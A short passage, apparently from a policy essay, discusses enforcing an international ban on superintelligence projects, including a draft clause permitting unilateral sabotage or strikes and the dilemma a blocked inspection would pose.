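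Members would also need to decide what happens after inspectors find something. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a scheme in which they would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows. The draft agreement goes further by allowing a member with "credible evidence" of a project to build superintelligence to sabotage or even bomb it as a last resort. The Council would review the attack, but the member would not need its approval beforehand. If China blocked an inspection prompted by an insider's report, the United States would have to choose between doing nothing and attacking a site that no inspector had seen.
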